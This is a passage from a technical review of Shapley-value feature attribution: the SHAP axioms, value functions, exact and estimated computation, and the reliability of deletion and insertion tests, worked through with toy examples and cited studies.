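The Saabas method explains a single prediction by following the patient's path through the tree and crediting the feature at each split with the change in average output. Its attribution for cough falls from 40 in the first tree to 25 in the second. The SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35, because cough adds 5 more in the second tree whether or not fever is already known. Fever's contributions are the same in both trees, so its SHAP value does not change.

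Saabas is inconsistent because it takes its order of features from the tree, so the order changes when the tree does. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) infer the inconsistency from its use of only one order, but a rule with one fixed order is consistent, as the counterexamples to Lundberg and Lee's theorem showed.

Some methods other than SHAP are also consistent. Lundberg and colleagues consider permutation importance consistent; it shuffles a feature's values and measures the rise in error. Leave-one-out is consistent, like every other semivalue, although Sarpong and Commey do not credit it with consistency in their comparison of methods. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME's default weights can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

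Integrated Gradients also violates consistency. With a baseline of zero, the functions x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² both output 1 at the point (1, 1) and 0 if either feature is missing. Each feature's marginal contributions are therefore the same in both functions, so consistency requires the same attributions. Integrated Gradients gives ½ and ½ for the first function but ⅓ and ⅔ for the second, because it also depends on how the output changes between the baseline and the input. Someone who cares about those changes may reasonably see this as an advantage.

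Consistency applies to signed attributions, but many charts rank features by absolute value. If a feature's attribution rises from −10 to −2, as consistency allows, the feature can drop down the chart because its absolute value has shrunk.

### Missingness and the dummy property

In a model that counts words, missingness means that a word absent from the document gets no credit. All six methods that Lundberg and Lee compared in 2017 had this property, so it is not a reason to choose SHAP over the others.

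The dummy property is stronger because it also covers words that are in the document but ignored by the model. An absent word is normally a dummy too, since an explanation method cannot switch it on. Sarpong and Commey define missingness slightly differently, as zero credit for a feature whose value equals the baseline. If the baseline is 40 working hours, a person who works 40 hours gets zero credit for hours. Missingness in this sense can fail when the baseline averages over the data, as it did for the person with average log-odds.

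Lundberg and colleagues kept the name "missingness" in their 2019 paper but used it for the dummy property. This closes one gap in the 2017 theorem by excluding rules that credit features the model ignores. It still allows rules that add features in one fixed order, so the 2019 theorem still needs symmetry.

The dummy property guarantees that a feature with a non-zero Shapley value changes the value function for at least one set of other features. The model itself may not use the feature, because some value functions respond to correlations in the data. A Shapley value of zero does not show that a feature has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 5 if exactly one of two warning lights is on and 0 otherwise, and both are on. Each light adds 5 if it is turned on first and subtracts 5 if it is turned on second, so both get zero, although the output depends only on these two lights.

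Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a neural network's output score back through its layers, can violate the dummy property. Sarpong and Commey note that some of its rules give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. This credit can mislead someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, such as a person's sex.

### Symmetry

By symmetry, two features with different exact Shapley values must contribute differently when added to at least one set of other features. Features with equal values may still affect the output in different ways. For example, if the joint effect of A and B were 12, then A, B and C would each get 6, even though C has an effect on its own and A has none without B.

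Saabas breaks symmetry in the first tree, where fever and cough play the same role but get 20 and 40 points. Lundberg and colleagues showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. An even split was the most popular answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as Saabas does. The study supports symmetry as a convention that people find natural, at least when the model is small enough to read. It provides less evidence about unequal features, because the participants saw only the symmetric tree.

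The axiom can give surprising results when features interact strongly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a case in which every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. This happens, for instance, when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. If three such features have the values 0.1, 2 and 50, the output is 10 and each feature gets 3⅓. The expected output is zero unless all three values are known, so the features are interchangeable in the value function. These attributions don't show a user which value is unusually large, but they correctly reflect that the prediction needs all three features.

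### Linearity

Linearity matters most for ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many models. In a sum of trees, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values in the individual trees. Tree SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for tree ensembles, therefore handles one tree at a time and adds up the results. Within each tree, it tracks how many subsets of features lead to each leaf, so it doesn't have to run the tree on every subset. It explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

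The same property applies to combined measures of performance. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that when two datasets are pooled, each feature's Shapley value for a classifier's loss is the sum of its values for the separate datasets. If performance is measured as a total over patients, a hospital could calculate how much each feature helps on each ward's patients and add up the results.

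Linearity guarantees that an ensemble's attributions are the weighted sum of its members' attributions, but only if the ensemble combines its members' outputs by that same weighted sum. The attributions of separate trees can't be added up this way if the trees take a majority vote, or if the software converts their sum into a probability. Linearity does not mean that the model is linear, or that an attribution grows in proportion to the feature's value.

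Methods that search for a best set of features generally lack linearity. Sarpong and Commey give the example of meaningful perturbations, a method that searches for a small mask that lowers a model's output as much as possible. The best mask for a sum of two models may differ from the best mask for either.

### Should importance be additive?

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether these properties are worth having. They study how much a feature matters across a whole population rather than in one prediction. They prefer LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures how much prediction error increases when a feature is dropped. They conclude that Shapley values take far more computation and offer little beyond LOCO.

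One of their objections is to efficiency. They see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. The running example supports this objection. Summing the Shapley values predicts an output of 5 for A alone and 11 for A and C together, but the actual outputs are 0 and 6. The sums are wrong by 5 for four of the eight sets of features.

The best reply is that efficiency is a rule for dividing a total and does not assume that the model is additive. Someone who wants to see the interactions can report them separately. Lundberg and colleagues do this with SHAP interaction values, which divide each feature's Shapley value into a main effect and its shares of interactions with other features. For the running example, they are:

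| | A | B | C | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The main effects are on the diagonal. The table shows that A and B contribute only as a pair, which isn't visible in the list 5, 5 and 6. The reply is weaker for interactions among three or more features, because the method covers only pairs. Suppose the model multiplies three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of 0. Each pair then gets ½ in total and each feature gets a main effect of −1/6, although no single feature or pair can change the product from 0 on its own.

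Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with a value ten times as large is ten times as important. A LOCO value has a clear meaning because it measures the effect of one specific change. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the criticism that Shapley values do not correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance.

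A value of 7.2 means that the feature raises the output by 7.2 on average when features are added in random order. If v measures explained variance, the values add up to the total variance that the model explains. But the critics are right that a value does not predict the effect of any one action, as removing A from the running example showed. If one feature's value is ten times another's, removing it will not necessarily lower the output ten times as much.

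Verdinelli and Wasserman's remaining conceptual objection is that the axioms refer to every subset of features, although most subsets make poor models that nobody would use. For a single prediction, however, the subsets show how features work together. Leave-one-out uses only the full set and the sets with one feature missing, which is why it counts the 10 from A and B twice. This reply assumes that the model's outputs on the smaller sets are meaningful, which depends on how one fills in the absent features. The objection is stronger in their own setting, where estimating the Shapley values can mean refitting the model thousands of times.

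### The axioms and feature selection

Feature selection means choosing a small set of features that is enough for good predictions. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against this goal.

A shared taxi shows how this can happen. Suppose three passengers live along one road and would pay 3, 7 and 10 to ride home alone. A shared ride costs as much as its longest trip, so together they pay 10, and their Shapley values of 1, 3 and 6 are a sensible way to split the fare. Now suppose the numbers measure how well three features predict an outcome, and a set of features predicts as well as its best member. The third feature alone achieves the full 10, so the other two add nothing once it is included. Their Shapley values still total 4, because each improves the prediction in some orders where it is added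 before the third. Keeping every feature with a positive value would therefore keep two unnecessary ones.

Symmetry causes a similar problem. If either of two features is enough to produce an output of 10, the axioms require an attribution of 5 for each. A good selection would keep one and drop the other, but symmetry forbids treating them unequally.

The best defence is that the axioms govern how to divide credit, not how to choose a set. Covert and colleagues note that the axioms do not apply directly to selection methods, which assign no amounts, but find counterparts to symmetry and the dummy property. For instance, if a best set contains only one of two interchangeable features, swapping it for the other must give an equally good set. Efficiency and linearity have no apparent counterpart, and the remaining properties do not single out one method. Selection methods therefore cannot be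 justified by uniqueness, which is the main argument for the Shapley value.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) takes a similar view of Shapley values for training examples, which people use to decide what data to keep. Fair scores are desirable because they prevent a poor example from being selected due to an inflated score, but they are not sufficient for a good selection. For features, this supports using Shapley values to find candidates, as long as one then tests how well the chosen features perform together.

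## Do the guarantees hold for the model itself?

SHAP first turns the model f into a value function v, by defining what the model would output if some features were absent, and then turns v into one number per feature. The axioms apply only to the second step. For example, the dummy property applies only to features that never change v, and a feature the model never uses may still change v. Whether we can learn anything about the model from the axioms therefore depends on how we build v.

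### Three ways to remove a feature

In the formulas below, x is the input to explain, x_S is its values for the features in S, and X is a case drawn at random from the data.

- The conditional value function averages the output over the cases that share the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The background value function keeps the known features and takes the others from random cases, whether or not the combination makes sense: v(S) = E[f(x_S; X_{N∖S})]. Many papers call it "marginal" or "interventional".
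- The baseline value function takes the absent features from one fixed case x′: v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}).

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations in 2017, but Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP typically compute the background version, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out. In general, the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

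A model with two features shows how much they can differ. The model outputs x₁. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The input to explain is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

| Value function | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Background | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
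| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in v(x₂). Every case in the data with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the conditional function gives 1 when only x₂ is known. Each feature then adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. The background function pairs x₂ = 1 with x₁ = 0 half the time, so knowing x₂ leaves the value at 0.5.

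The attributions in all three rows satisfy all four axioms for their own value functions. In the first row, symmetry requires x₁ and x₂ to receive equal attributions because they are interchangeable in v, even though the model never uses x₂.

### The axioms as claims about the model

Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms as claims about the model f and look for cases where conditional Shapley values violate them. Their example for the dummy axiom is a model that outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, equally often, but in one very rare case both are 5. The model outputs 25 for that case and about 2.5 on average. Either feature alone identifies the case, so x and y each get half of the difference, 11.25.

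They found the same problem in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, such as age, sex, body mass index and blood measurements. They predicted disease progression with Lasso regression, a linear method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The model used only three of the ten features. Conditional values taken directly from the data gave non-zero attributions to the unused features, while a baseline value function gave them zero.

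Sparse data is another part of the reason, besides correlation. Few patients share exactly the same body mass index or blood measurement, and if no other patient shares any of a patient's values, any single feature identifies that patient. In every order, the first feature added then gets the whole difference, so all ten attributions are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. They also tried averaging over patients with similar rather than identical values, but the attributions then depended on how similar the patients had to be. These problems are a strong argument against estimating conditional expectations directly from a small dataset, but a weaker one against estimating them with a good statistical model of the data, which adds its own assumptions.

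Their counterexample to linearity is less convincing. They add a second model, which outputs x, to the one that outputs y². If each model is explained with only the feature it uses, y gets an attribution of 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second, but 13.25 from the sum of the models. If both models are explained with both features, y gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Linearity holds for any fixed list of features, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For a tree ensemble, one therefore has to explain every tree with the full list of features before adding up the results. Sundararajan and Najmi saw large failures of linearity with only two small trees.

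Symmetry can fail even when the features are independent and the conditional and background functions are therefore the same. Suppose a model outputs x + y, where x is 2 in 90 percent of cases, y is 2 in half of them, and both are 1 otherwise. For the input (2, 2), x gets 0.1 and y gets 0.5, although the output depends on both in the same way. These values seem defensible as a description of why the prediction is above average, since a y of 2 is more unusual than an x of 2. They would mislead someone who read them as the model's sensitivity to x and y.

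Consistency can fail in the same way. Suppose x is 1, 2 or 3, equally often and independently of y, and the model changes from √x + y to x + y. The output is now more sensitive to x everywhere, but for a case with x = 2, x's attribution falls from 0.03 to 0, because 2 is the average of x, while √2 is slightly above the average of √x. The axiom still holds for v, because x's contributions to v fall too, even though the model's output depends more on x.

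### A uniqueness theorem for a fixed baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the third value function, with a single baseline, and call the result Baseline Shapley. They also prove a uniqueness theorem for it that refers to f instead of v. When features are continuous, the usual four axioms are not enough for this, because Integrated Gradients satisfies them too. The theorem needs two more:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the attributions.
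- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature's value does not lower its attribution.

Conditional values can violate demand monotonicity badly. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100x + y with three equally common cases of (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the case (1, 0), y gets an attribution of 16.1. Both y and the output are higher in the case (1, 1), but y's attribution falls to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so a low y is a sign of a high output.

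According to the theorem, only Baseline Shapley satisfies linearity, the dummy property, symmetry and the two new axioms, subject to some technical conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the attribution problem. The proof uses scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and make the input's values non-negative. It then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease when a feature increases. Linearity allows the two functions to be attributed separately, and an existing economics theorem about dividing the cost of a shared service determines their attributions.

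Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, which uses proportionality instead of demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ and the input (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. Each method is unique given its own axioms, so uniqueness cannot determine which one to choose.

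The theorem also takes the baseline as given. In the model that outputs x₁, a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ all the credit for the input (1, 1), and a baseline of (1, 1) gives it none. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For example, a baseline with the same age as a refused loan applicant restricts the explanation to things the applicant could change. If no baseline stands out, averaging Baseline Shapley over many baselines gives the same result as the background value function. Averaging preserves the dummy property, linearity and demand monotonicity, but not symmetry or consistency with respect to f.

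### What conditional values describe

Background and baseline functions run the model on inputs that may never occur, and nothing in training determines how the model behaves on them. In the two-feature example, the background function uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), although x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data.

A second model, which outputs x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂), gives the same output as the first on every case in the data. For the input (1, 1), the background function gives x₁ an attribution of 50.5 and x₂ an attribution of −50, which add up to the difference of 0.5 being explained. The conditional function gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, since it uses only cases that occur. Someone who wants to know how the model would respond to corrupted or manipulated data needs to know about the 100(x₁ − x₂) term, but it is mostly a distraction for someone explaining predictions about real cases.

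Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional function is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. If v(x₂) is meant to be a prediction from x₂ alone, it should use everything that x₂ implies, including the value of x₁. The background function returns 0.5 because it ignores that information. The argument is good if v(S) is meant to measure what the features in S reveal about the output, but weaker if the question is which inputs the model uses in its computation.

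*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also prefers conditional values, arguing that a model's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. It plays down the advantage of giving zero to unused features because most models use every feature to some degree, but Lasso dropped seven of the ten features in the diabetes model. The zero also matters to an auditor who has to check whether a model uses a forbidden feature such as sex. But a model that ignores sex may use a close proxy for it. A conditional attribution for sex could reveal this where a background attribution would be zero, so the auditor has reason to compute both.

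Some software draws every absent feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations than the background function does. In the study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated this variant highest for clarity, but that is no evidence that the inputs used to compute the attributions are realistic.

### Causal value functions

Correlations and the model's formula don't show what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. If only an employee's education is known, the background function draws age and seniority from all employees, so it ignores that education can lead to promotion. The conditional function draws them from employees with the same education. This accounts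 for promotion but also shifts the employee's age, even though education has no effect on age.

The do-Shapley value avoids both problems by using

$$v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

which is the expected outcome Y if someone set the features in S to their values and let the consequences follow. Setting education then affects seniority but not age.

In the two-feature example, the attributions depend on why x₁ and x₂ are equal. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0, as with the background function. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, so the attributions are 0.25 and 0.25, as with the conditional function. The data look the same in every case, so we cannot use them to determine which attributions are right.

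For this reason, Parafita and colleagues assume that the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, is already known. They also assume that the graph and the data together determine v(S) for every S, a condition called identifiability. Both assumptions are demanding for most datasets. When they hold, a feature with no causal path to the outcome always gets zero, and a feature that affects the outcome only through other features still gets credit.

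Computing do-Shapley values used to require a separate formula for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model and simulate every intervention with it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation further by using the fact that many interventions are equivalent. For example, if x₂ affects the outcome only through x₁, then setting x₂ makes no difference once x₁ is set. The exact algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of distinct interventions, which can be close to the number of features, n, or as high as 2ⁿ. The paper also proves that if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any group of them. This makes identifiability quick to check, but the check relies on the causal graph being correct.

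### Exact values and estimates

Most users don't get the exact Shapley values of the value function they choose. Tree SHAP can compute them for tree ensembles, but for neural networks the problem is #P-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm very unlikely. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard approach of running the network on every subset of features. This approach ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor with more than 20 features.

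Their own method groups subsets, calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output across each group, and splits the groups whose bounds are too loose. It gave exact values for tabular data with up to 25 features. For a dataset with 60 features, it narrowed each value to within 10 percent of the output in 13 seconds but could not reach 1 percent within ten minutes. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds. The tabular networks in these tests had fewer than 200 hidden neurons, so exact values for large networks are still far from practical.

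Everyone else relies on estimates, which can add up to the right total even when the values for individual features are wrong. The simplest method, permutation sampling, averages each feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of orders. In the running example with features A, B and C, any single order gives the right total of 16 but gets A and B wrong by 5 each. With 25 random orders, A or B still has a 23 percent chance of getting a higher estimate than C, which has the highest true value. With 100 orders, the chance is about 3.5 percent.

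Kernel SHAP's estimates also always sum to the right total, but its estimates for single features are biased, so they can be off even when averaged over many runs (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). The bias disappears as the sample approaches the full set of subsets.

Pairing improves the estimate with little extra computation. Whenever the software samples a set of features, it also runs the model on the set's complement, which contains all the other features. In the running example, this means combining the order A, B, C with its reverse. A adds 0 in the first order and 10 in the second, so averaging just these two gives the correct value of 5. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* why pairing helps in general. The Shapley value depends only on the differences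 between v(S) and the value of S's complement, and pairing removes everything else from the regression.

They compared 11 estimators on eight models, using roughly 100 model runs per feature. The table shows typical errors for four of the estimators on five of the models. Each entry is the square root of the reported mean squared error, so it is in the units of that model's output and is comparable only with other entries in the same column.

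| Estimator | Text sentiment (14 features) | Images (16) | Cancer (30) | Health survey (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 1.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0088 | 0.0059 | 0.0057 | 0.025 | 0.87 |
| Regression MSR | 0.0056 | 0.0032 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0068 | 0.0036 | 0.0020 | 0.0076 | 0.36 |

Leverage SHAP is a version of Kernel SHAP that samples subsets more efficiently. Regression MSR, by Witter, Liu and Musco, fits a simpler model to v, computes that model's Shapley values and corrects them using the remaining errors. Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, adds selected interactions to the regression. Its errors are three to eight times smaller than those of permutation sampling. *PolySHAP* (2026) also extends Kernel SHAP with interactions. Adding half the possible pairs lowered the mean squared error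 in all 14 test cases, by a factor of about two to seven.

Good results on tree models may not carry over to neural networks. Researchers often test estimators on trees because the exact Shapley values are easy to compute. One method in the comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues assumes that features interact only in groups of at most four. It was the most accurate on most of the tree models but did much worse on the text and image networks, where larger interactions matter. Boetius and colleagues also found that the tree-based version of Regression MSR was accurate on some neural networks and poor on others.

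A single run of an estimator also does not show its error. Repeating the run shows how much the values vary, but this takes time. On a dataset with 22 features, 100 runs of Kernel SHAP with the largest feasible sample took 346 seconds, while Boetius and colleagues' method found the exact values in 25 seconds.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, has a different problem. It applies Shapley values to each layer and passes the results back through the network, instead of applying them to the network as a whole. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this can go wrong using the product x₁x₂x₃, where all three features equal 1 and each Shapley value is ⅓.

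Suppose the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. The last step has two inputs, so each gets ½. The half for x₁x₂ is split equally between x₁ and x₂, so the attributions are ¼, ¼ and ½. If the network computes x₂x₃ first, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. Both sets add up to 1, but both violate symmetry, and they differ even though the two networks compute the same function.

DeepLIFT, which Deep SHAP builds on, has the same weakness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that DeepLIFT generally violates symmetry because its attributions depend on the network's weights and on the paths from each feature to the output. Permutation sampling gets closer to the Shapley values as it samples more orders, but a larger sample cannot correct Deep SHAP's attributions in the product example, because the error comes from splitting the calculation into layers.

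## How do deletion tests work, and how far can they be trusted?

A deletion test can grade any ranking of the features, but the tester has to decide what replaces a removed feature, how many features to remove and whether to retrain the model. Each choice can change which attribution method scores best.

### From a ranking to a score

The tests use the same kind of value function v as SHAP, most often with a single baseline. Let N be the set of all n features and T_k the k features with the highest attributions. The two simplest scores are

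$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = v(N) - v(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness, the usual top-k deletion score, is the fall in the model's output after removing the top k features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other features. Lower is better, because a small fall means the top k features are enough to keep the output close to its original value.

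Instead of fixing k, a tester can remove the features one at a time, from the top of the ranking down, and run the model after each step. The outputs form a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the areas under the two curves as sums:

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v(T_k)$$

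A good ranking should make the output drop sharply early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so a low deletion area and a high insertion area are better. The deletion area equals n · v(N) minus the sum of the comprehensiveness scores for every k, so it measures the same thing as comprehensiveness without requiring a choice of k. Each curve takes n runs of the model, and the tester averages the areas over many inputs.

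In the running example, where A and B produce 10 together and C adds 6, three possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Sufficiency, k = 2 | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 6 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 12 | 26 |

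The ranking A, C, B has the best deletion area and the worst insertion area. Putting A first helps when features are removed, because the joint 10 is lost immediately, but hurts when they are added, because A alone produces nothing. The choice of k also matters. On comprehensiveness, the ranking A, B, C beats C, A, B at k = 1 but loses at k = 2. In a model without interactions, the same order would do best on all of these scores, because each feature would change the output by the same amount no matter when it was added or removed.

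The conflict also arises outside toy models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations differently. Some researchers combine the insertion and deletion curves into one score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which presents a method for optimising the areas under these curves, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. In the example this gives 18, 16 and 14, so C, A, B comes first, although A, C, B is better at lowering the output.

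### Why researchers use them

Attribution methods often disagree, so people need a way to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. There is usually no correct answer to compare the explanations with. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox, because checking an explanation requires the knowledge of the model that the explanation was supposed to provide.

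A deletion test removes features from an input and runs the model again to see how its output changes, so it needs no labels or human judges. People can only judge whether the features in an explanation look plausible, not whether the model used them. Without deletion tests, explanations often aren't measured at all. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in seven included a user study.

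### The baseline can decide which method wins

Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with different baselines, which added noise, filled the removed pixels with one colour, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, or scrambled the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by picking a suitable baseline.

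Insertion scores were more stable. Across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, they ranked the methods in roughly the same order on ResNet50, but less consistently on a vision transformer. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

To explain the instability, Picard and colleagues study linear models, whose output is a constant plus the sum of each feature's value times its weight. If the tester replaces removed features with zero, each feature contributes its weight times its value until it is removed, so the deletion area is smallest when the features with the largest products are removed first. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out all rank a linear model's features by these products. Saliency maps use only the slope of the output, so they rank features by weight.

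For example, take a linear model with weights of 1 and 3, a constant of zero and an input of (4, 1). The output is 7. The products of weight and input are 4 and 3, so ranking by product puts feature 1 first, while ranking by weight puts feature 2 first. Removing feature 1 first gives outputs of 3 and then 0, for an area of 3. Removing feature 2 first gives 4 and then 0, for an area of 4. Ranking by product gives the smaller area, which is the better score, as Picard and colleagues state in their first proposition.

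Their other proposition concerns a tester who adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. It says that ranking by weight then gives the lowest deletion area. The proof has the wrong sign. With positive weights, this noise raises the output, and it raises it most for the feature with the largest weight, so the lowest area comes from putting the smallest weight first. The proposition would hold if the tester subtracted the noise. The table gives the average areas for the example, with one more case added:

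| What the tester does to a feature | Area, feature 1 first | Area, feature 2 first | Ranking with the lower area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with 0 | 3 | 4 | By product |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 | 16.5 | 17.5 | Smallest weight first |
| Subtracts noise between 0 and 1 | 11.5 | 10.5 | By weight |
| Replaces it with −1 | −2 | −3 | By weight |

The last row shows that Picard and colleagues' conclusion holds despite the error, since changing the replacement value from 0 to −1 alone reverses the best order. If the tester replaces every removed feature with a constant c, the best order is by weight × (value − c), which is also each feature's Shapley value relative to that baseline. The two baselines represent different changes to the input, and each order is correct for its own baseline. A test is unfair if it removes features using one baseline to grade an attribution computed with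 another. Cai and colleagues also warn about this mismatch.

That accounts for the disagreement in a linear model, where every baseline is a valid comparison point. In an image classifier, however, a baseline may not remove anything. When Picard and colleagues filled a whole image with one of the common baselines, ResNet50 often still predicted some class with confidence. Even if a grey rectangle looks empty to a person, the network's prediction may depend on it.

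### Inputs unlike the training data

Like the background value function, a deletion test can run the model on inputs unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the removed features mattered. The earlier models, which output x₁ and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂), agree on every real case. A deletion test that replaces x₁ with 0 at the input (1, 1) creates the input (0, 1), which never occurs in real cases. This lowers the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 101.

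Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80 percent of the deletion score came from images close to it. They conclude that insertion rankings are stable for a bad reason: the curve starts from an image that is all baseline, and the methods that score best are those that most quickly restore an image the network can handle.

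They found a trade-off among the usual baselines, where those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling the deleted region with realistic content from an image generator does not solve this. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a test removes the snow, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill in more snow, so the classifier's output hardly changes and a correct attribution gets a bad score. They instead construct a baseline image for each network that produces no activity in its second-to-last layer. This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the usual ones, but that does not show that it ranks attribution methods correctly.

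### Tests with known answers

Checking whether a test ranks methods correctly requires a model whose workings are known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built such models in *AttributionLab* by setting every weight by hand, because a network trained on artificial data may not use the features its designers expect. When the researchers trained one on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, it reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects near the edge.

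One of the networks Zhang and colleagues built by hand counts the white pixels in an image, divides by 30 and outputs the remainder. Only the white pixels matter, and they all matter equally. Zhang and colleagues ranked 11 sets of attributions, including random and constant ones, by how well each matched the white pixels. This ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the insertion ranking and 0.98 with the deletion ranking.

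These figures are the strongest evidence for the tests, but the scoring made agreement almost inevitable. The ordinary scores would not work for this network because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged. Zhang and colleagues instead counted the steps at which the output changed. Each of these steps removes or adds exactly one white pixel, so the adapted score in effect compares the attribution with the correct answer.

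They used the ordinary scores for another network, which identifies the most common colour among four patches on a dark grey background. The tester replaced pixels with black, which looks almost the same as the background. In one version, the network ignored any colour it was not designed for. In the other, such colours triggered arbitrary activity, as unfamiliar inputs can in a trained network. The correlations with the true ranking of eight methods were much lower:

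| Network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of white pixels, adapted scores | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Most common colour, ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Most common colour, reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The ranks that Zhang and colleagues list for the last case imply even lower correlations, of −0.36 and −0.19. The method that ranked second by the true answer came seventh on insertion and last on deletion. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison with the true answer takes the sizes of the attributions into account, while insertion and deletion use only their order. That difference cannot explain why the scores got worse when only the network's reaction to unfamiliar colours changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are unreliable, and their results support that for images with an arbitrary baseline.

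### Retraining the model

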